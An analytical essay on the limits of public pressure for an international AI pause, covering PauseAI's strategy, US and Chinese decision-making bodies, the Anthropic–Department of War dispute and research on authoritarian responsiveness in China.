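# Limits of public pressure where AI governance is international or authoritarian

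## Why might public pressure fail to produce a global AI agreement?

American companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and Chinese companies build most of the rest. Since 2023, several campaign groups have asked governments for a pause, meaning a halt to the training of more capable systems until developers can show that they know how to control them. Most of the campaigners want the pause to be part of an international agreement.

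Campaigners for a global AI agreement rely mainly on public pressure, but such an agreement depends on people whom voters and protesters can barely reach. Public pressure means attempts by people outside government to change a decision by making it politically damaging or rewarding. It is called mass mobilisation when it works through numbers, as with marches, petitions, letters from constituents and votes. The alternative is elite persuasion, which uses argument and evidence to convince the few people who decide, or the people they listen to. Diplomatic persuasion does the same across borders, through official or unofficial talks.

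### Why campaigners want an international pause

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries, argues in its *Theory of Change* that AI development has not been paused because companies and countries are racing each other. The company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the leading country gains economic and strategic power, so even a politician who fully understood the danger might refuse to slow AI down at home. PauseAI therefore does not expect any country to pause alone. It wants a small group of countries to start a treaty that others would join, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as precedents.

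According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, a Greek version of an AFP report, former software engineer Zack M. Davis said at a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November 2026 that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would. About 150 people attended (HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports about 100). The protesters wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were to meet in Shenzhen the following Thursday, to negotiate a ban on AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities.

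Another problem is leakage. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a June 2026 post, Matilda da Rui and Fournes point out that a pause fails if developers can train their systems somewhere the treaty does not apply. In August 2026, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* similarly called on the EU to lead work on a temporary pause that would last until governments had drafted a global treaty.

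A demand to pause AI development only if other countries do too is more sensible than an unconditional one, but harder to turn into a slogan. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an opinion piece in Transformer, expresses doubt that many people will rally behind a request that company heads commit to pausing "if everyone else does too".

### What kind of agreement, and what kind of talks

A treaty binds states under international law, but a US president can ratify one only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block it. Campaigners' usual model for an AI treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a ban, proposed a draft treaty along those lines in May 2026.

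Like a treaty, an executive agreement binds the United States internationally, but the president concludes it without a Senate vote, on his own authority or under a law that Congress has passed. A political declaration is a public statement of intent with no legal force, and a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. An understanding between leaders that one side describes afterwards is looser still. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), for example, the source for the agreement is the US Treasury Secretary, who spoke to a television channel after the Shenzhen meeting.

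The legal form of an agreement affects how much influence the public has over it. US senators can block a treaty, which gives their voters some influence over it, whereas a president can make an executive agreement or a declaration with little input from senators or voters. Campaigners prefer a treaty, which is the form most open to pressure from American voters but also the hardest to pass.

Diplomats distinguish Track 1 dialogue, in which officials speak for their governments, from Track 2 dialogue, in which experts without official authority can propose ideas that no official could yet endorse. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is Track 1 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about catastrophic risk, are Track 2.

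### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on mass mobilisation runs as follows.

1. A worldwide limit on frontier AI needs the consent of at least the US and Chinese governments.
2. Mass mobilisation works through elections, a free press and the right to organise.
3. China's leaders, the negotiators who prepare summits, and the security establishment of each country (its military, intelligence and national security bodies, which work largely in secret) are little exposed to any of these.
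4. So their consent must come from elite and diplomatic persuasion.

Step 1 is hard to dispute if the race reasoning is right, since either country could defeat a limit by ignoring it. The best evidence for step 2 comes from campaigners. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing because no one who votes for her has raised the subject. Six months of letters from constituents who will remember the issue at an election then make it politically possible for her to act. Drawing on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, they say politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Without elections, it is unclear what a large movement could threaten politicians with. But governments without elections may still fear unrest or value their standing, so step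 2 describes how pressure works in democracies and does not prove that it can't work in other ways.

Step 3 holds more firmly for Beijing than for Washington. The Shenzhen meeting came shortly after midterm elections in which Trump's party lost ground. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the result had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. If he is right, even the elected government in the talks is partly beyond voters' influence. However, Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the relationship as steady. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen noted that a deal on farm trade could help Trump in agricultural states after those losses. So some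 voters do influence the summit, but they have a concrete stake and electoral weight in particular states, and people who worry about AI have so far had neither.

Step 4 assumes, without justification, that people who are unmoved by protests are open to argument. A general who can ignore a march can also ignore a scientist, so perhaps neither method works on him.

The conclusion can also be read in three ways, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. The modest reading is that an agreement needs persuasion as well as pressure. This is true if at least one indispensable government is beyond the reach of mass mobilisation, and it leaves a movement plenty to do in the United States. A bolder reading is that persuasion is enough. This requires both Washington and Beijing to accept a burdensome limit because of argument alone, against the wishes of rich companies and probably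 some of their own generals. The strongest reading is that no amount of pressure, in any country, would change what either government offers or accepts. Steps 1 to 3 support the modest reading, but the other two need separate evidence.

### PauseAI's theory of change

PauseAI itself accepts the modest reading. Da Rui and Fournes, who is the organisation's chief executive, list five conditions for a pause:

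1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. a broad view among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. political will in several major powers, enough to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready for use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI says it can supply the public mandate, the political will and the capacity to use a crisis. It leaves elite agreement and the framework mostly to credible experts and policy organisations such as MIRI and ControlAI, which briefs legislators. In this division of labour, the briefers make the argument and PauseAI's supporters show that voters care.

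The need for a public mandate came up at a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. The idea that a movement can use a crisis comes from the activists Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind" when an event suddenly brings in far more people than a movement normally has. Only a movement that already exists can exploit such a moment. Da Rui and Fournes expect political will to snowball, because holding out becomes harder as more countries regulate AI.

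The four-step argument applies most strongly to that third condition, which concerns major powers, because PauseAI's strength is in Europe. Da Rui and Fournes call the idea that China is determined to race "partly a self-fulfilling story", since American hawks use it to justify racing and China then responds. They point to a 2024 Communist Party plenum that called for oversight systems for AI safety, and to a 2025 Chinese framework that added loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to its list of risks. They also cite Chinese scientists who signed international warnings, and a Chinese public that is optimistic about AI but worried about catastrophe. They acknowledge a reported $295 billion Chinese plan for data centres.

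Nearly all of this evidence concerns elites. A party document and a scientists' statement suggest that Beijing might be persuadable, but they do not show that a Chinese citizens' movement could form or would matter if it did. PauseAI wants to build chapters and partnerships across Asia, but it admits that it has no organised presence there yet, and its budget prioritises new Asian chapters only if income reaches about $1 million a year.

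One commenter thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because the United States and China develop frontier AI and PauseAI operates in neither. An Australian volunteer replied that every country has some influence on others, and that Australia has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China. The volunteer had first estimated a 15% chance of a pause treaty and had since raised the estimate, but it was still far below 50%. The commenter guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if the push starts with American policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Someone else suggested non-aligned states such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore as go-betweens. In all of these proposals, another government would persuade Beijing, and protest would influence it only indirectly.

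PauseAI's record is respectable for its size. On less than $600,000 since 2023 it has produced:

- a London march of about 300 people in February 2026, which it describes as the largest AI safety protest up to then;
- a campaign by twelve national groups around the AI summit in India, with thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries;
- briefings for more than 40 members of the German Bundestag;
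- an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind with the signatures of 60 British policymakers.

Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the London march out of concern about present-day harms came to support a pause on their own at the closing assembly. An attendee disputed this in the comments, saying that nobody had converged on anything, that each table had listed its worries, and that the organisers had chosen the pause as the march's demand beforehand. A later London march again drew "hundreds"; Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* places it after the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents. No event in this record has yet tested whether a movement can change a major power's position.

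### The case for negotiating quietly

Some critics think a public movement could do harm. In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the commenter TsviBT relayed an argument from a private group chat that the people now gathering political will for an AI treaty are not highly skilled political operators, and that those who are tend to capture unclaimed political will. For example, the US set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railroads, which arguably came to use it against their competitors. AI companies might similarly form a sham self-regulating consortium, win a treaty exemption for "safety research", and continue their work while the treaty stops everyone else. Someone in the chat preferred behind-the-scenes diplomacy, and TsviBT granted that private political will has "some degree of natural protection" that a public movement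 lacks. He did not think the danger outweighed the benefit of campaigning for a stop.

PauseAI answered that a single clear demand makes tampering easy to spot, and that its federal structure lets the central body stop a chapter from using the name. Another commenter observed that the railroads captured a regulator, which can happen however the regulator was created. That seems right, and it weakens the case for secrecy in particular, because insiders can slip an exemption for favoured companies into a text that no outsider is reading.

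Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) is the fullest published case against building a mass movement for AI safety. Leicht argues that useful AI policy changes with the technology, while a mass movement cannot keep changing its demands. Its members also cannot see extinction risk fall, so they cannot tell whether they are succeeding. He expects stronger neighbouring causes, such as jobs or hostility to big technology firms, to then take over the movement. He also expects that once opponents can show that funders built it, they will dismiss the sincere public concern that existed before it. He prefers expert advocacy, plus narrow groups that speak for a definite constituency.

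Leicht writes about domestic regulation, so he gives no reason to think that Beijing would listen to experts. He credits popular opposition with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down, but he objects to manufacturing such opposition. His point about shifting demands also fits a treaty campaign badly. He contrasts AI safety with Brexit, which had one large, simple goal, but a global pause is also a large, simple goal, even if its technical details prove difficult. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to a rival precedent, the climate movement, which owed much of its success to uniting a patchwork of groups behind a common aim.

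His argument about guilt by association is stronger. PauseAI concedes that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from its advocacy to protect their position in the middle. Persuading elites depends on such experts, who evidently see close association with a public movement as a risk.

PauseAI had claimed that policymakers never act without a constituency. A commenter at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out that the US executive had banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, with no visible public campaign behind the decision. PauseAI gave up the claim in its reply. (Da Rui and Fournes had already allowed that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a constituency, though the worldwide text, a 2005 UN declaration, is not binding.) PauseAI still argued that a lasting international pause goes against the interests of a powerful industry and of governments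 that want supremacy, and that one executive can undo what another does overnight. That is a good reason to want a constituency in the United States, where the presidency changes hands on a schedule. It is a much weaker reason in China, where a leader who has been persuaded does not face a scheduled election that could replace him.

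## Who decides on frontier AI in Washington and Beijing?

About a dozen bodies in Washington and Beijing could agree to a limit on frontier AI or block one. Some regularly face voters, judges and reporters. Others, in both governments, publish almost nothing.

### Washington

The US president has the most power over an AI agreement. He can conclude one on his own authority unless it takes the form of a treaty, and he directs the agencies that would carry it out. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can now punish only his party and whoever hopes to succeed him.

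The National Security Council, where cabinet members and White House staff prepare decisions on defence and foreign policy, is harder for the public to pressure. The national security adviser, who runs its staff, does not need Senate confirmation. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, does not cover the council.

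The Treasury leads the talks with China. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, ran the 2025 trade negotiations. The defence act Congress passed in late 2025 also lets the Treasury block American investment in some high-risk Chinese technology, as Fox News reported. Unlike most voters, investors and exporters watch these decisions closely.

The Department of Commerce decides which chips American firms may sell to China. An AI limit would probably need similar controls, because a government that controls the supply of advanced chips can restrict who trains large systems. Export control law exempts Commerce from the usual duty to publish draft rules for comment and from most court review. The Treasury and the State Department also helped to draft the curbs that came just before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The economist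 Alicia Garcia Herrero told the paper that Xi's team now had to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. Beijing therefore has good reason to try to persuade senior officials in Washington.

Congress is more exposed to public pressure than any other body in either capital. Democrats and allied independents had won at least 55 Senate seats by 12 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so a treaty backed by every Democrat would still need about a dozen Republican votes to reach two thirds. Congress does much of its work on AI through the annual defence act. The act for 2026 requires senior Pentagon officials to form a committee that will write policy on advanced AI and its risks, according to the legal institute LawAI. Lawmakers left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers sell to US companies before selling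 abroad, according to MeriTalk.

The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, has no formal vote on an agreement. But it would have to comply with any limit on military systems, and senators usually want to hear from generals before they accept an arms treaty. Voters influence the department only through the president, who appoints its head, and through Congress, which funds it.

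### Beijing

In China the Communist Party makes the important decisions and the ministries carry them out. The Politburo has about two dozen seats and its Standing Committee has seven. Xi Jinping heads both, and also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The party's Central Committee, with about 200 full members, formally elects the Politburo every five years, next in 2027, but senior leaders settle the list beforehand. None of these leaders needs votes from ordinary citizens. They do listen to experts. In April 2025 a university professor lectured at a Politburo study session on AI.

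The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023, sets national priorities for research, so it would have a say in how hard China pushes frontier AI. It publishes very little about its meetings.

Ordinary Chinese people have more contact with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services that the public uses. It publishes draft rules for comment, and in 2023 it softened several duties in its generative AI rules after companies and scholars commented on the draft. It has no authority over military systems.

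The foreign ministry presents China's positions on AI at the United Nations and to other governments. Foreign diplomats can reach it easily, but its officials carry out policy that the party leadership sets.

The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence and counter-espionage. It could block an agreement by advising the leadership that the Americans would cheat, and no Chinese legislator or newspaper could challenge that advice in public. Foreigners can talk to its think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which takes part in Track 2 meetings and makes proposals on AI.

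Even a modest deal between Washington and Beijing could involve people other than the negotiators. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government needs a domestic system that makes the major companies report dangerous AI incidents before the two can warn each other about them. Beijing could probably order this within weeks. In the United States, mandatory reporting might well require a law, which would give Congress, the companies and the public a chance to intervene.

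### Whom leaders have to please

A leader's office gives him the power to sign an agreement, but his reasons for signing depend partly on the people who keep him in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built selectorate theory on this idea and set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in power.

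Suppose a leader has a budget *R* and needs a coalition of *W* people. He can divide the money among them, giving each *R/W*, or spend it on something that benefits everyone and is worth *v* to each person. His coalition prefers the public benefit when *v* is greater than *R/W*. If the budget is $1 billion and the coalition is 1,000 people, each member would get $1 million, and hardly any public service is worth that much to one person. If the coalition is 50 million people, each would get $20, which is less than clean water is worth to them.

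The size of the selectorate, *S*, affects loyalty. Someone who deserts the leader for a challenger has roughly a *W/S* chance of a place in the challenger's coalition. If 1,000 people rule and 100,000 could take their places, a deserter has about a 1% chance of keeping his privileges, so he stays loyal even to a leader who governs badly. In a two-party democracy, the chance is closer to one half, and supporters leave more readily.

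A limit on frontier AI would be a public benefit because it would lower a risk to everyone, while most of the losses would fall on developers, their investors and the armed forces. An American president, who depends on voters, should therefore have more reason to want one than Xi has. But this is only true if voters notice the benefit, which is hard when the benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen. Leaders in Beijing could also agree to a limit without public pressure. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the ruling coalition itself, so its members have a private reason to prevent it. If Xi were convinced, he would have fewer people to win over or compensate than an American president would.

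I would not lean on the theory too hard where China is concerned.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a review article on applying selectorate theory to autocracies, questions whether the theory's two key concepts, the selectorate and the winning coalition, help where formal rules for replacing leaders are missing or don't matter. It also criticizes how researchers measure the two groups. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether Xi's winning coalition consists of seven people or several hundred. Clarke and Stone (2008) argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the statistical method behind the results in *The Logic of Political Survival* omits a relevant variable and so biases them, which weakens the evidence that coalition size explains most of democracy's benefits. These criticisms don't undermine the theory's more modest point that leaders pay most attention to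 people who could remove them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

If the public cannot influence the security establishment even in a democracy, a public fight with it should change nothing. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such a fight with the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Department of Defense ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. With those terms in place, the Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

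In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

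After Anthropic refused, on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the formal letter that followed covered only work on the Department's own contracts.

The Department had a democratic argument, since an elected president appoints the Secretary of War and nobody elected Amodei. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the government. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon also denied any plan to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single mission. If both were right, the exceptions made little practical difference at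 the time, and the dispute was about who would set the limits in the future.

Employees and customers reacted quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same two uses, and that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics left over the controversy. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT because OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon on "all lawful use" terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

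In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 about a thousand signed a letter against a deal that lets the military use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful purpose", but Google kept the deal. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons for the different outcome: layoffs have weakened employees, Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists where they organised, and competitors have accepted similar terms. The contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply.

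The courts split over the measures against Anthropic. Judge Lin suspended them in March, CBS News reported, and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after it had taken two of the three measures. By the time of the August ruling, it had also abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery.

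Anthropic brought a second case, under a different procurement law, in the federal appeals court in Washington. Retired officers, former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations filed briefs supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the judges still declined to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "during an active military conflict", referring to the war with Iran. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one. The majority held that the Department of War could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. It also held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

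Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Congress also acted, though slowly. A House committee voted 25 to 16 along party lines to reject an amendment that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse high-risk uses, according to the news digest Briefly. In June the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft defence act for 2027. The rules would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses,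 and they would bar AI from ever deciding to launch a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also ban the use of AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Negotiators were still working on the final text in November. When Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026) announced that she had voted against the bill, mainly because of the war with Iran, it also claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI. A voter who cares about military AI would find it hard to reward or punish her for that vote.

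By late November, public pressure had not changed the Department's position. The Department still barred Claude from its own work and insisted on "any lawful use". The pressure had swayed OpenAI, which has millions of customers who can leave, and had helped get limits onto the Senate's agenda.

Even so, the ban came from the president and a political appointee, not from a secretive bureaucracy defying elected politicians. The Department's own security agency had cleared Anthropic, and its officials had identified no supply chain risk before 2 March. The president and the appointee announced the ban on social media and, Lin found, wanted to make a public example of the company. They cared about a different audience from the people who signed the letters.

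### How secrecy limits public oversight

The dispute reached judges and senators because a rich company refused in public. Most military AI contracts attract far less attention. News of Google's deal leaked, and a researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues still had not heard of it. Even suppliers know little about how their products are used. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Department uses Claude, so it could not check compliance with its two restrictions.

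Members of Congress can supervise agencies by looking for problems themselves, like police on patrol, or by waiting for citizens and interest groups to complain, like a fire brigade waiting for an alarm. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that members mostly wait, because it takes less effort. But citizens and interest groups cannot complain about a programme they don't know exists. Amy Zegart added in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that voters seldom reward members for overseeing intelligence agencies, so few members spend the years needed to become good at it.

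Secrecy also limits what courts can do. In early 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their own messages. A few months later Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked a secret order for the phone records of Verizon's customers, part of a bulk collection programme that had run undisclosed for years. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue. The programme continued until 2015, when an appeals court ruled that existing law did not authorise it and Congress ended it.

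Scholars disagree about how typical this is. Michael Glennon, in *National Security and Double Government* (2014), argued that a few hundred senior officials set most national security policy whoever wins elections, which would explain why Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's policies. Jack Goldsmith, who served in Bush's Justice Department, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that courts, journalists and lawyers constrained presidents after 2001 more than their critics thought. The Anthropic case fits Goldsmith's argument better, since the company got a judge to examine the government's reasons. But Anthropic had a contract, a grievance and the money for lawyers, and campaigners against frontier AI usually have none of these.

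Secrecy would also weaken public control over an AI agreement after it was signed. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell what runs inside them. If a classified programme broke a limit on training, voters would probably learn of it from a leak, if at all, and a leak is much less likely in China.

### Where elections make a difference

Democracy and autocracy differ most clearly in their exposure to public pressure through the legislature and the courts. American senators can refuse a treaty or write limits on military AI into law, and a company can sue the Secretary of War and win in at least one court. A Chinese AI company could not expect to do the same against the People's Liberation Army. Elections also change who oversees the Pentagon: Democrats take over the congressional committees in January 2027 and have promised intense scrutiny, including of its contracts,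 according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The United States and China differ much less in public access to the few people who would negotiate an agreement. An American citizen has little more access to the National Security Council's deliberations than a Chinese citizen has to the foreign ministry's. Chinese citizens can have more opportunity to comment on published rules, since the Cyberspace Administration invites comments on its AI rules and the US Commerce Department does not have to do so for chip controls.

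Congress is the body most exposed to voters in either capital, yet it may make a deal with China harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter controls on advanced chips in the new Congress, and that Beijing sensed "a storm coming".

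## Does the Chinese government respond to public pressure?

The Chinese government often gives way to public complaints, even though it faces no competitive elections. Political scientists call this authoritarian responsiveness. Most of the evidence concerns local officials and everyday grievances. It is much less clear that the same pressure could affect the few national leaders who would decide whether to limit frontier AI.

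### Threatening a county government

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes Chinese county governments answer their residents. Most counties run a website where people can post requests, and the researchers managed to post one on each of 2,103 sites. Each request came from a fictional unemployed man who wanted help getting Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households.

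The researchers divided the counties at random into four groups of about 525. One group received only the request. In the other groups the man added a line:

- that his neighbours had the same trouble and they would work out "what we can do together";
- that he would have to report the matter to higher officials;
- that he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

Without an added line, 32% of counties replied. A hint of joint action raised that by about 10 percentage points and a threat to go to higher officials by about 8, though the gap between the two could be chance. A line professing party loyalty added 4 points, which could also be chance. The hint of joint action also made officials more likely to reply publicly. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials who fear a crowd want it to see them helping, while those who fear their superiors would rather settle the matter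 quietly.

A very mild threat had real effects, but most counties ignored it. The experiment also measured only replies, because there was no real applicant to receive the benefit.

The result is hard to extend to national leaders. County officials' superiors count protests against them when rating them, so the officials may fear a crowd largely because the province's leaders will hear about it. The Politburo Standing Committee has no superiors, and although its members have their own reasons to fear unrest, a few dissatisfied neighbours would not worry them.

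### Complaining in public and in private

In 2020, Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested whether private complaints about pollution work better than public ones in China, as they should if only quiet persuasion works there. *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises the results. China's environment ministry automatically records the emissions of 24,620 large plants every hour. For eight months, volunteers from three non-governmental organisations complained when plants in the experiment exceeded the limits. Some complained privately to the regulator or the firm. Others posted nearly the same words publicly on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

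*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024) reports a field experiment in China in which public complaints about polluting factories cut violations by 62%, while private complaints made only a small difference. When the researchers paid for extra likes and shares on the public complaints, regulators became nearly 65% more likely to inspect the factory. Public complaints also seemed to shift regulators' attention away from economic growth.

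The same argument, put to the same kind of official, worked far better when made in public. But the volunteers were useful to the central government because they were asking local regulators to enforce limits that Beijing had already set. Campaigners for an AI limit have no such rule to cite. If China adopted one, public complaints might help to enforce it, but only if people could detect violations. The ministry's sensors reveal a polluting factory within an hour, but there is no comparable way to detect a large training run.

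### What the censors remove

Censorship is some evidence of what worries the authorities. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) compared two explanations for it. One is that censors remove criticism of the state. The other is that they remove anything that could help people act together without the government's direction, whether or not it criticises the state.

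In the first half of 2011, King and colleagues used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the one-child policy to a video game. The researchers found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. They then subtracted the share of posts censored outside the bursts from the share censored during them. The average difference was 27 percentage points for events that could lead to collective action, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

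The tone of a post made little difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of posts about three sensitive events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, and about 10% of posts on three policy topics. In both groups, the rate was similar for posts that attacked the state and posts that supported it. Censors also removed a local site's posts praising Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

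If this still holds, a Chinese blogger can call the country's AI policy reckless but cannot gather a crowd around that opinion.

Later researchers think the government tolerates less criticism than originally claimed. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, noticed that many posts in the sample coincided with campaigns in which the government had asked for comments on its proposals. Leaving up criticism it had requested is weaker evidence that the government tolerates criticism in general, and they concluded that "a more conservative version" of the original claim was in order. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that a growing body of evidence supports the collective-action explanation, but argues that this explanation cannot account for every decision to censor.

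The data also come from before Xi Jinping took over the party in late 2012, and they don't include arrests or what people never dared to write. During the pandemic, it was risky to criticise a policy that Xi had made his own. In May 2022 he told the party to fight all speech that questioned it. That November, censors deleted a post that put ten sceptical questions to the National Health Commission, although none of them called for protest. Criticising China's AI strategy could become just as risky if Xi tied his authority to it.

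### When local protests join up

China has many protests, and the authorities tolerate a good number of them. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) attributes this tolerance to what Beijing can learn from protests. Because people take risks to join them, Beijing can treat them as credible evidence of local problems that officials may be hiding. The danger to the party comes when separate local protests turn into a movement about national policy.

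Qin and colleagues studied how easily protests spread between Chinese cities through Weibo. They combined records of thousands of protests and strikes from 2006 to 2017 with 13.2 billion Weibo posts. They used reposts on unrelated subjects to measure how closely cities were connected, then checked whether protests spread along those connections once Weibo existed. A protest in one city made protests elsewhere within two days about a third more likely than average. The protests that followed were mostly about the same cause, but some were about a different one, such as a pollution protest following a corruption protest.

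Just before Weibo launched in 2009, the largest weekly wave of protests reached cities with about 4% of China's population. By 2013 that share was nearly 15%, compared with an estimated 6% had Weibo not existed. Protests spread even though censors left almost nothing online about where and when to meet.

Leaving complaints online shows officials what people want, but it also helps protests spread. With a campaign against frontier AI, the risk of protest would outweigh the value of the information, because the campaign would have to connect people in many cities around a national policy.

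### What protesters have won

The best-known disputes of recent years fit no simple rule.

| Case | Who objected, and to what | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, from 2011 | City residents, to smog and incomplete official figures | Published fuller figures and set targets for cleaner air |
| Heshan, 2013 | Local residents, to a uranium processing plant | Cancelled it a day after a march |
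| Lianyungang, 2016 | Local residents, to a possible plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel | Suspended the plan after several days of protest |
| Genetically modified food crops, from 2009 | Consumers and nationalist commentators, to modified rice and maize | Held back planting for over a decade, then approved maize and soya |
| Delivery apps, from 2020 | Riders, journalists and readers, to algorithms that set punishing deadlines | Wrote rules on algorithms and detained an organiser |
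| Zero-COVID, 2022 | Students, workers and other city residents, to lockdowns | Dropped most restrictions and detained some protesters |
| Wuhan robotaxis, 2024 | Taxi drivers and a taxi company, to driverless competitors | Let the service expand |

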